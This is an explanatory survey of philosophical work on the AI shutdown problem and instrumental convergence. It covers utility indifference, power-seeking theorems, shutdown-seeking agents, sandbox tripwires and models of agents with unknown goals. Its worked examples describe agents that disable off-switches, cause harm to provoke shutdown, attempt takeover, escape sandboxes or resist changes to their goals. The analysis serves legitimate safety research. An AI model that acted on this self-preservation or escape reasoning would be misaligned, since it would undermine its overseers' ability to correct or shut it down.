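# Academic philosophers on shutdown-seeking AI and instrumental convergence

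## The shutdown problem and the argument that most goals favour survival

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that does useful work, lets people switch it off, and does not try to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Much of the problem's interest comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means, including survival, resources and power. If the thesis is right, an agent with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off.

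Since 2023, a group of academic philosophers has re-examined both ideas. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to be shut down. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. Both papers came out of a fellowship for philosophers that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran in 2023. The Center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page dates the drafts to 31 May and 14 June of that year.

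### Expected utility and the off-switch

Most of this literature treats an agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent scores every outcome with one utility function. For each act, it weights the scores by how likely the outcomes are given that act and adds them up, then picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose a delivery robot scores a parcel delivered on time at 10, a late parcel at 9 and an undelivered one at 0. It can leave its off-switch alone, in which case there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody presses the switch before the parcel arrives. The expected utility of that act is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Or it can stop to disable the switch, which guarantees delivery but makes the parcel late, for an expected utility of 9. So the robot disables the switch. Its utility function covers parcels and nothing else, and survival matters only because a robot that is off delivers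 nothing. (Talk of what such an agent "wants" is shorthand. As Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out, anyone who objects to the word can read it as what the agent acts as if it wants.)

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They were after corrigible agents, meaning, roughly, agents willing to let people change their goals, and they took shutdown as the crudest case of correction. Their question was whether any utility function would lead an agent to behave as follows:

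1. It shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to bring the press about.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if those obey the button too.
5. It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues thought that punishing an agent for tampering with its shutdown mechanism was a poor fix, because the agent would still gain by staying on. It would therefore have reason to look for a form of interference that the designers' definition of tampering doesn't cover.

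They looked instead at joining two utility functions: a normal one, which applies if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown one, which applies if somebody does. The trouble is how many points to award for shutting down. Within a single utility function the scale is arbitrary, and doubling every score changes no choice. Once a designer joins two functions, the exchange rate between them matters a great deal. Give the robot a third act, driving erratically so that people become 90 per cent likely to press the button, with a late parcel if they don't. Its expected utilities then depend on the score for shutdown like this:

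| Score for shutting down when pressed | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 18.9 |

The robot will try to prevent the button from being pressed if the score for shutdown is too low, and will misbehave to get it pressed if the score is too high. If the score is 10, exactly what the robot gets for delivering a parcel on time, it doesn't interfere with the button.

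Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from Stuart Armstrong, generalises that middle row. It adds a correction to the shutdown score, recalculated for each act the agent might take, so that the agent expects the same utility if someone presses the button as if nobody does. The agent is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed, and will not give up even a little utility to change the odds of a press.

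But the balance breaks the fourth requirement. An agent writing control software for construction machinery will not make even a slight sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button, because the correction compensates the agent for whatever goes wrong after the press. The balance also breaks the third requirement. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. Suppose it can also build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the unpressed branch is worth 10, and the correction raises the pressed branch to match. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, so the agent builds it. This example is harmless, but an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to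 doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet solved the shutdown problem, and Thornley has since proved three theorems showing that the difficulty also arises for a wider class of agents.

### Useful to have, likely to pursue

The robot resists shutdown because of the particular numbers in the example, but the instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to think that most goals would also lead to resistance. The thesis's first source is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

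Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, and nobody supposes they have a drive to do it. Bostrom paired this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very capable agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. An observer can therefore infer little about an agent's ends from its intelligence, but the hope is that they can infer more about its means.

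Bostrom argues that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

The argument for self-preservation is that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often make success more probable by acting later, so it has a reason now to survive. Bostrom says that such agents would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also thinks that keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic than staying alive, because a program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on.

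Gallow distinguishes two claims within the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that survival, resources or power would be useful to the agent, and the second is that the agent is likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same distinction and calls the first claim "Goal Realization" and the second "Goal Pursuit". Bostrom's formulation moves from the first to the second with the word "implying", and Gallow rejects that inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, for example, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because, even leaving aside the chance of failure, he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

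The delivery robot example shows the same gap. Guaranteed survival raises the robot's expected score by 3 points, from 7 to 10. Disabling the switch made the robot late, which lost it only 1 point, so it disabled the switch. If the delay had lost it 4 points, it would have left the switch alone, even though survival would have been just as useful.

One might reply that such things would have little downside for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to prevent us from predicting from the armchair. This seems a fair point about preferences, but it is less persuasive about effort. If greater skill lets an agent disable a switch in a second where it once took an hour, the act uses up less of nearly anything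 the agent might care about. Still, the reply cannot show that the remaining downside is always smaller than the gain, as the second claim requires.

### Turner and colleagues' theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis its best-known formal version. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning that consists of a finite set of states, moves that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for which move to make in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward (or, in some of the paper's results, more average reward).

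In their small example, an agent starts at a fork. It can go left into one room, right into another, or straight into a shutdown state, and it can never leave whichever one it enters. Each room has two spots beyond its doorway. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot or walk between them. In the left room, it can stay at only one spot, and from the other it must step back at once. The eight states are the start, the shutdown state, two doorways and four spots.

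Where the agent should go depends on where the rewards are. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, relabel it in every possible way by shuffling which state gets which reward, and count how many versions favour each choice. In the simplest case, one state gives a single point of reward, the others give nothing, and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. The point can go in any of eight states. Shutdown is the best choice if the point is in the shutdown state, and entering a room is best if it is in one of the four spots in the rooms. The other three states are the start and the doorways, which the agent only passes through, so a point there favours neither choice.

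The general proof relies on swapping rewards. In Thorstad's example, the reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for each spot in the left room and 1 for each spot in the right room, so the agent shuts itself down. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for one of the right-hand spots, the agent goes right and stays there. Every reward function that favours shutdown can be matched in this way with one that favours going right, and no two share a match. So among the rearrangements of any reward function's rewards, those that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour going right. Because the right room has a second spot to stay in, for some reward functions they are fewer.

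Suppose that one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, and that neither overlaps with the remaining alternatives. The theorem is roughly that, for any reward function, at least as many of its relabellings make it optimal to end up in the first set as in the second. Turner and colleagues use the word "most" for this relation, in a weaker sense than the ordinary one because it allows a tie. The preference for the right room over the left holds however heavily the agent discounts the future. Their result for shutdown is narrower and covers only policies that maximise average reward in the long run. They illustrate it with Pac-Man. If the maze and the ghosts are kept but the usual scoring is dropped, most relabellings of a reward function still make it optimal to avoid dying at once, because a living player can reach thousands of other end states.

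Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as how well the agent could do from that state, averaged over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Even here, a move that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In an appendix they describe an environment with a handful of states, where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Keeping the extra option open is a detour for an agent whose best outcome lies along the shorter route. Gallow's billionaire example illustrates the same point.

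The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues say that the policies machines learn are rarely optimal and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Counting relabellings still does not predict how AI systems will behave, because developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad raises a related objection. Turner has since added a warning to a blog post on the theorem, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, that reward functions are not goals and that reward usually serves to update the network during training.

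That warning is relevant to the agents that companies now build. A language-model agent starts as a large neural network. Gradient descent, in effect automated trial and error on a huge scale, adjusts the network until it predicts text and carries out instructions well. Developers then connect it to tools such as a web browser and give it a task in words. Nobody writes a utility function into it, and engineers understand too little about how the network works to identify one, so whether the agent's choices fit any single utility function is an open question.

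## Goldstein and Robinson's proposal: an AI whose only goal is to be shut down

When Soares and colleagues joined two utility functions, scoring shutdown too highly gave the agent a reason to misbehave until somebody pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson take that high score to its limit and propose an AI that values only its own shutdown. Most attempts to choose a safe goal for an AI look for one that matches human goals. Goldstein and Robinson call their alternative "beneficial goal misalignment". Developers pick a goal that is harmless, easy to reach and probably of no use to anyone, then set things up so that the AI must do something useful to reach it.

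### A button in a safe

Goldstein and Robinson would place the shutdown-seeking AI in what they call an unfriendly environment, where barriers keep it from shutting down until it has done useful work or gained a dangerous capability.

Suppose developers worry that their AI will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and they offer to open the safe themselves once the AI has finished certain tasks. An AI that cannot hack might have a one-in-a-million chance of cracking the codes and a 90 per cent chance of finishing the tasks, so it does the tasks. If its chance of cracking the codes later rises to 99 per cent, it opens the safe and presses the button instead, and it has no reason to hack anything else first.

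Developers can use different barriers for other dangers. If the AI isn't supposed to reach the internet, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. If the AI is a robot that is supposed to stay in one room, they can put the shutdown button in the next room. They can also order an obedient AI not to shut down, so that it can shut down only by learning to disobey. Ideally, the assigned work is the easiest route to shutdown, and every other route requires a large leap in ability. If the barriers are too weak, the AI shuts itself down without doing any work, and the developers learn that they need a better environment.

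### Defining and rewarding shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for their proposal, the first of which concerns specifying an AI's goals. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts an AI so that it earns more reward, developers have to decide what they want and then write a reward function that captures it, and both steps can go wrong. In one experiment, designers who wanted an AI to stack toy bricks rewarded it for the height of the bottom of a brick, and the AI flipped the brick over instead of stacking it.

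Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. Developers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold, then put a shutdown button in the training environment and give a large reward for each press. They could also use the same goal for an AI doing any job, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips is little help in designing an AI that runs a business.

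But an AI trained in this way might come to value pressing the button for its own sake. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down. Conitzer (2026), who develops the proposal further in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that an AI that values shutdown by any means is risky too, because it might blow up the world to achieve it. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

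Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal deeper into the learning process, and cite Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and acts to maximise expected reward. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can exclude them all, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, because an agent stops acting once it stops receiving observations. They prove that death in this sense has the same value to the agent as entering a state where the reward is always 0.

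The sign of the other rewards then determines whether the agent avoids death. If it can die now or run for three more steps at a reward of 0.5 each, living is worth 1.5 and death 0, so it lives. If each step's reward is 1 lower, living is worth −1.5 and death is still worth 0, so it dies. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards normally doesn't change how such an agent behaves, but here it does because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some other action is worth more than 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

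Hutter has since become more cautious about the interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and think it just as natural to treat it as ignorance. Designers could do without the interpretation by giving an agent a small negative reward for every step it runs and zero reward once it is off. This rewards being off, so in theory it avoids the problem of the disconnected button. It doesn't guarantee that training produces an agent with that goal, and Goldstein and Robinson accept that their AI might learn a different one, such as shutting down as many times as possible.

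### Why success ends the process

The second benefit concerns entrenchment, which is what happens when an agent that has already reached its goal keeps spending resources to make slightly more certain of it. Goldstein and Robinson derive it from three assumptions:

1. The agent maximises expected utility.
2. It gives every contingent event some probability above zero, so it is never certain that it has succeeded.
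3. Its utility depends only on whether it has at least reached its goal.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if at least a thousand paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. After making a thousand, it might be 99 per cent sure of success, since it could have miscounted, so its expected utility is 0.99. Another hundred paperclips might raise that to 0.999. By the time it has made a million, it is 99.999 per cent sure and can gain only another 0.00001. But it would gain nothing by stopping, and it places no value on the steel and electricity it uses, so it carries on until it is competing with people for them.

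An agent whose goal is to make exactly a thousand paperclips has no reason to make more, but it can still keep recounting them to check the total. Adding a deadline helps if the agent is sure what time it is.

An agent that succeeds in shutting down cannot entrench afterwards, because it is off. If shutdown means that the agent no longer exists, it also cannot wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because by Descartes' argument an agent that is thinking knows that it exists. Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before the shutdown attempt.

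A shutdown-seeking AI has some reason to disempower people first if it fears that an attempt at shutdown could fail and that people would then prevent another. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to take over is itself risky, because people may block it. Suppose an immediate attempt at shutdown has a 99 per cent chance of success. A successful takeover might raise that to 99.99 per cent. But if the takeover works only 90 per cent of the time, and failure means that people keep the AI running, the overall chance of shutdown is about 90 per cent, so the AI does better to attempt shutdown immediately.

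They add that people who notice a takeover attempt could let the AI shut down. That is sensible advice, but it undermines the first reply. If a failed takeover also ends in shutdown, the AI's total chance of shutdown from attempting one is 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 1, or about 99.99 per cent, and attempting a takeover becomes the better plan. The AI is deterred only if it expects people to keep it running after they catch it, which they would strongly want to avoid.

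How long the shutdown has to last also matters. An AI that wants a temporary shutdown might set up defences beforehand so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off, especially if it has some other goal to return to. Goldstein and Robinson think that an AI that wants a permanent shutdown has less reason to entrench itself. A reader of the 2023 draft concluded the opposite, because if people might one day turn the AI back on, it has a reason to make sure that they can't. This objection seems right. Before it presses the button, the AI can always make it a little more likely that it will stay off, just as the paperclip-maker can always make success at its own goal a little more likely. A narrower goal, that the present run should end whatever happens later, is the least open to entrenchment.

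An AI could also regard every copy or similar version of itself as part of itself. It might then try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of them are off. Goldstein and Robinson list this as a belief the AI must not acquire, but offer no way to prevent it. Conitzer adds that even an AI that cares only about its own shutdown might help other AIs shut down, if it reasons that similar AIs will think as it does. Its helping them would then be evidence that they will help it. Only some theories of rational choice endorse that reasoning, and giving the AI the goal of shutting down without other AIs' help might be enough to avoid it.

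### The tripwire

The third benefit, which Goldstein and Robinson think is perhaps the biggest, is that a shutdown-seeking AI can act as its own tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI down automatically when it shows signs of danger. Ordinary tripwires need someone to specify the danger and watch for it, and the AI has every reason to avoid detection. Martin and colleagues had already suggested that an AI that wants to die would not need watching, since it would destroy itself once it was competent enough. Hacking ability is dangerous in an AI with most other goals, but the AI in the safe example uses it on the safe.

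Goldstein and Robinson doubt that such an AI would be unusually motivated to acquire dangerous capabilities, even though it needs them to get out. They argue that those capabilities would help with most goals, so other AIs would seek them too. This argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, so it will not reassure anyone who shares Gallow's doubts. Goldstein and Robinson also argue, without relying on the thesis, that the AI will use whatever it acquires only to shut down. They admit that the tripwire is little help against an AI that has some other goal and behaves well until its developers release it, or one whose goals change spontaneously.

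Conitzer describes how to build the tripwire from two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it. A simple shutdown button sits just outside it, and the outer sandbox, which is as strong as the developers can make it, surrounds both. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal, for when it can't, is to do its assigned work. If the developers fear that the AI will learn to manipulate people, they can have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves puzzles about what people believe and want. Solving these should be easier than real manipulation.

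Conitzer then asks what would have to be true for this to be provably safe:

1. For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. At some point developers test an AI that lies between those two levels, before trying anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button at once.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

If all four conditions hold, nobody ever builds an AI at a dangerous level. Conitzer offers this two-line argument mainly to show how much has to go right. An AI that learned in training to complete every objective might break the third condition by finishing its work before it shuts down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, objects to the fourth condition, calling it "an assumption no engineer can supply".

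### Misbehaving to be switched off

Soares and colleagues worried that an AI might provoke people into pressing its shutdown button. That worry applies fully to this AI, and Goldstein and Robinson present it as a dilemma. The AI is unsafe if it harms people to make them switch it off, and useless if people keep switching it off before it has done its work. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks such agents are unlikely to be very useful.

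An example with made-up numbers shows how the dilemma arises. The AI scores 1 if people shut it down and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of an act is the probability that it leads to shutdown.

| Act | Chance of shutdown |
|---|---|
| Do the work | 80% |
| Produce disturbing images | 95% |
| Cause serious harm | 99% |

The AI causes serious harm. If people shut it down just as reliably for the images, it would have no reason to go further, and it would be useless but not harmful. So whether the developers end up with a harmful AI or a useless one depends on how readily they shut it down.

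Readers of the draft pressed this point hardest. One noted that an ordinary AI has a reason not to threaten people, because they may respond by switching it off, whereas this AI's goal is to be switched off. Another answered that people should commit to shutting it down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. That would reduce the harm, but it would also make threats the AI's quickest way to be shut down and leave the developers with an AI that does no work.

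Goldstein and Robinson make three replies. The first is that developers can redesign the environment after each failure, since an AI that gets itself switched off has failed safely. If it produces disturbing images instead of the cute animals the developers asked for, they can start again with a version that gains less from doing so. Goldstein and Robinson think the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that no effective environment is possible. This seems too generous to the proposal, as a developer needs some assurance that a particular environment will work. The severity of the failures also matters, since developers can tolerate disturbing images more easily than serious harm. Conitzer adds that if developers respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder, they eventually have an AI that is dangerous and still can't get out of the inner sandbox.

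Another reply is to punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. The developers would cut the AI's computing power until it is almost off, leaving too little for it to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown, and keep it in that state for a while. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the AI may then judge misbehaviour a less effective way to get shut down than doing the work.

Goldstein and Robinson don't say whether the AI cares when it is shut down, and the reply depends on this. If it cares only whether it is eventually shut down, it values a slow shutdown as much as a fast one. Serious harm still has a 99 per cent chance of leading to shutdown and doing the work only an 80 per cent chance, so the AI would still choose harm. To deter such an AI, the developers would have to make it doubt that the slow shutdown will ever finish.

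Suppose instead that shutdown loses 1 per cent of its value with every day of delay, and that the work takes 30 days. The work is then worth 0.8 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.59. Causing harm is worth 0.99 if people respond by shutting the AI down at once, but only about 0.54 if the shutdown takes 60 days, so the punishment works. On these numbers, the punishment has to last about three weeks longer than the job, however long the job is. For a job that takes a year, the developers would have to leave a harmful AI partly running for more than a year, and the AI would have to believe that they would do so.

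The 2023 draft contained a different idea: giving the AI a "happy" shutdown to seek and a "sad" one to avoid. This brings back the problem of balance. Suppose the happy shutdown scores 1 and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of reaching it by continuing to work. The AI then has a reason to resist any sad shutdown that scores less than 0.8, but unless the sad shutdown scores less than about 0.81, causing serious harm is still the better bet.

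Their last reply is that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their methods safely, and then build AIs with other goals for the public. This would avoid what they call a safety tax, the loss of usefulness that comes with making an AI safer and might tempt some firms to skip the precaution. They acknowledge that the deployed AIs would have no tripwire. Because those AIs would have ordinary goals, they might also have the usual reasons to resist shutdown.

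### Successors and predecessors

Another objection to the draft was that AI systems may write new versions of themselves. Versions that don't seek shutdown will outlast those that do, so they would accumulate over time even if nobody chose them. Goldstein answered that an AI designing a successor faces the same risks as people designing an AI, so it would want its successor to seek shutdown too. The published paper makes a similar argument about assistants that the AI builds.

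The critic replied that an AI whose only goal is its own shutdown has no reason to care what its successor wants. Goldstein's answer covers successors that might interfere with the AI's shutdown, but not one that helps the AI finish its task, sees it switched off, and then turns to something else.

Several readers also said that the idea was old. Goldstein replied that Soares and colleagues had considered it only briefly, and asked for other examples, which the critics did not supply. But twelve days before the draft appeared, Zhang (2023) had proposed an AI whose ultimate goal is to cease to exist, in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*. The AI's assigned task is secondary, much as in Conitzer's later version. The 2016 work on AIXI also described the tripwire, in a paragraph of its conclusion. Goldstein and Robinson's contribution is the detailed case for the idea, including the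 argument about entrenchment and the replies on manipulation.

### Compared with utility indifference

Goldstein and Robinson grant that utility indifference has one clear advantage, since it is designed to remove the incentive to manipulate people. But they argue that developers would find it much harder to train an AI to hold the exact balance between its normal goal and shutdown than to reward it for shutting down. Their proposal avoids the need for that balance inside the AI, but developers still have to adjust the environment so that work is a better route to shutdown than misbehaviour.

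Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their AI may not be corrigible, because it might notice that it would be less likely to shut down without its shutdown goal, and so resist anyone who tried to remove the goal. They reply that an AI that lets people shut it down is safe without being corrigible. Developers could presumably switch it off first and change the goal afterwards. An AI that wants only its present run to end would have no reason to object, but one that wants to stay off for good would have a reason to, because developers who plan to retrain it also plan to turn it back on.

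## Gallow and Tarsney on what an agent with unknown goals would do

Goldstein and Robinson make their AI predictable by choosing its only goal. Gallow instead considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose goals nobody knows. He grants two assumptions that he thinks are open to doubt: that Sia would have desires at all, and that we should treat those desires as a random sample from all possible desires unless somebody designs them carefully.

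### The model

In this model, a world is a complete way for history to go. Sia's desire function, D, gives each world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. P_A(W) is how likely Sia thinks W is, supposing that it does act A. Sia chooses an act with the highest expected utility, where the expected utility of A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds.

We don't know D, so Gallow treats each D(W) as a random draw. Sia's desires are "sampled randomly" if the draws meet three conditions:

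1. They all have the same mean.
2. Each is as likely to fall a given distance above the mean as the same distance below it.
3. They are independent, so learning how much Sia values one world tells us nothing about how much it values another.

The results also depend on whether Sia faces a small-world decision, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, or a grand-world decision, in which each outcome includes the act Sia chose and so can follow from only that act. Suppose Sia can bring about any outcome with certainty, and also has one act whose result is uncertain. In the small-world version, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, because Sia can choose an act certain to produce the outcome it likes most. In a grand-world version, Sia might prefer not to know what is coming, and the uncertain act could then be best.

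Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world decisions, because an agent can care about its actions as well as their results. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi, and could take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. We shouldn't assume away the possibility that Sia would rather keep calculating.

### Even odds between two acts

Gallow's central result is that if Sia's desires are sampled randomly, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A. This holds for any two acts, in both small-world and grand-world decisions.

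The proof relies on symmetry. Reflecting a desire function about the mean moves a world 3 points above the mean to 3 points below it. Because the draws are symmetric and independent, the reflected function is just as likely as the original. A's lead over B is the sum, over all worlds, of (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) × (D(W) − the mean). Reflection reverses the sign of every term, so a lead of 2 points becomes a deficit of 2 points. The distribution of the lead is therefore symmetric about zero, and A and B are equally likely to be ahead.

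If the delivery robot could only disable its off-switch or leave the switch alone, and we knew nothing about its desires, we would have to consider the two options equally likely, because for all we know it might want the parcel not to arrive.

An act has even odds of beating any one rival, but with three or more acts, this doesn't make every act equally likely to be the best. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen, which is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four. The bound holds because beating some rivals is evidence that an act's expected utility is high, which can only improve its odds against the rest.

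### Three biases

Gallow finds that Sia, even with random desires, is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world given the act, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An act certain to lead to one world scores 1, and an act that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability scores 0.5. The uncertain act's expected utility is the average of four randomly drawn utilities, so it tends to lie closer to the mean than the certain act's, which is a single draw. The certain act is therefore more likely to have the highest expected utility of several acts, and also more likely to have the lowest. Gallow proves this for desires drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). In his example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

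Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia may leave more to chance by enhancing its own mind, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. If Sia is highly disruptive, staying alive may also leave more to chance than ending its life.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Sia can then reach three worlds. In two of them it keeps its desires and gets either a or b, and in the third it changes its desires and gets a. It will change its desires only if it prefers the third world to both of the others. Gallow says only that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the strength of Sia's desire for each world is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the three is equally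 likely to be the best, so the probability is 2/3.

The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. A "sophisticated" chooser, which predicts what it will want later and plans around that, compares the first prize with the best of the others. Gallow gives no figure here either, but if there are five prizes and the strength of Sia's desire for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, Sia waits with probability 4/5. A "resolute" chooser, which picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, is also likely to wait, because only one of the plans takes the first prize.

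This bias towards more choices can favour survival. If shutdown leads to one world and staying on lets Sia choose any of four tasks, Sia stays on with a probability of 4/5, by the same calculation as for the prizes. But Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that the bias is not a drive to survive. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play and face a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds. This gives Sia six possible plans, five of which begin with playing. A resolute Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan would risk its life in the first round with a probability of 5/6. Taking the safe option at the start leaves less to chance than the other plans, which counts in its favour, but Gallow still expects Sia to be much more likely to play.

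He also stresses that one act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. In their replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection, that instrumental convergence may not be enough to support the most alarming conclusions.

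A reader of Gallow's 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that the even-odds result compares whole plans, whereas the thesis is about early steps. Even if any two plans were evenly matched, nearly all the best plans could begin with improving technology. In the prize game, for example, taking the first prize and waiting to take the second are evenly matched as plans, yet Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 4/5. Gallow had told the same reader that there are two opposing biases. An early step towards power opens up more plans, but those plans leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. Whether Sia would take that step depends on the sizes of these biases, so it can't be settled by the even-odds result.

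### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

The bias towards preserving desires is the most directly relevant to shutdown. Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut it down if their purpose is to change its desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can give up a goal without ever failing to take the required means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take those means, it no longer has the goal.

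A critic simplified one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she leaves it unfinished. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, since she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that means-rationality normally forbids an agent to throw away the means it will need later, but not when the means is the goal itself.

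In an online discussion of the timing problem, Southan conceded that keeping a goal is usually rational and claimed only that abandoning it is not irrational. He also allowed that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Several participants in the discussion pointed out that an agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, while an agent that judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then might prefer to switch to something very easy. Southan denied that the argument assumed either kind of agent. But Gallow's Sia judges by its present desires, because D scores whole histories. If Sia wants the wall to be blue, it now gives a low score to any history in which it loses interest and leaves the wall unfinished. The question of whether an agent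 judges by its present or future goals therefore doesn't undermine Gallow's calculation, though it may matter for agents less attached to their goals.

### Power as a wider set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to seek power. He imagines an expected-utility maximiser moving through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a probability distribution over those outcomes. The more lotteries an agent can choose from in a given position, the more power it has there.

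To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, Tarsney assumes that every reshuffling of its utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or symmetric about a mean.

One position has more power than another by inclusion if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with more power, because the agent can never do worse there and, given some utility functions, can do better.

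If the stronger position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, a condition Tarsney calls interiority, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the weaker position, the agent can give any one of them a 60 per cent chance and each of the others 20 per cent. In the stronger position, it can give any one of them 80 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes does better in the stronger position, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

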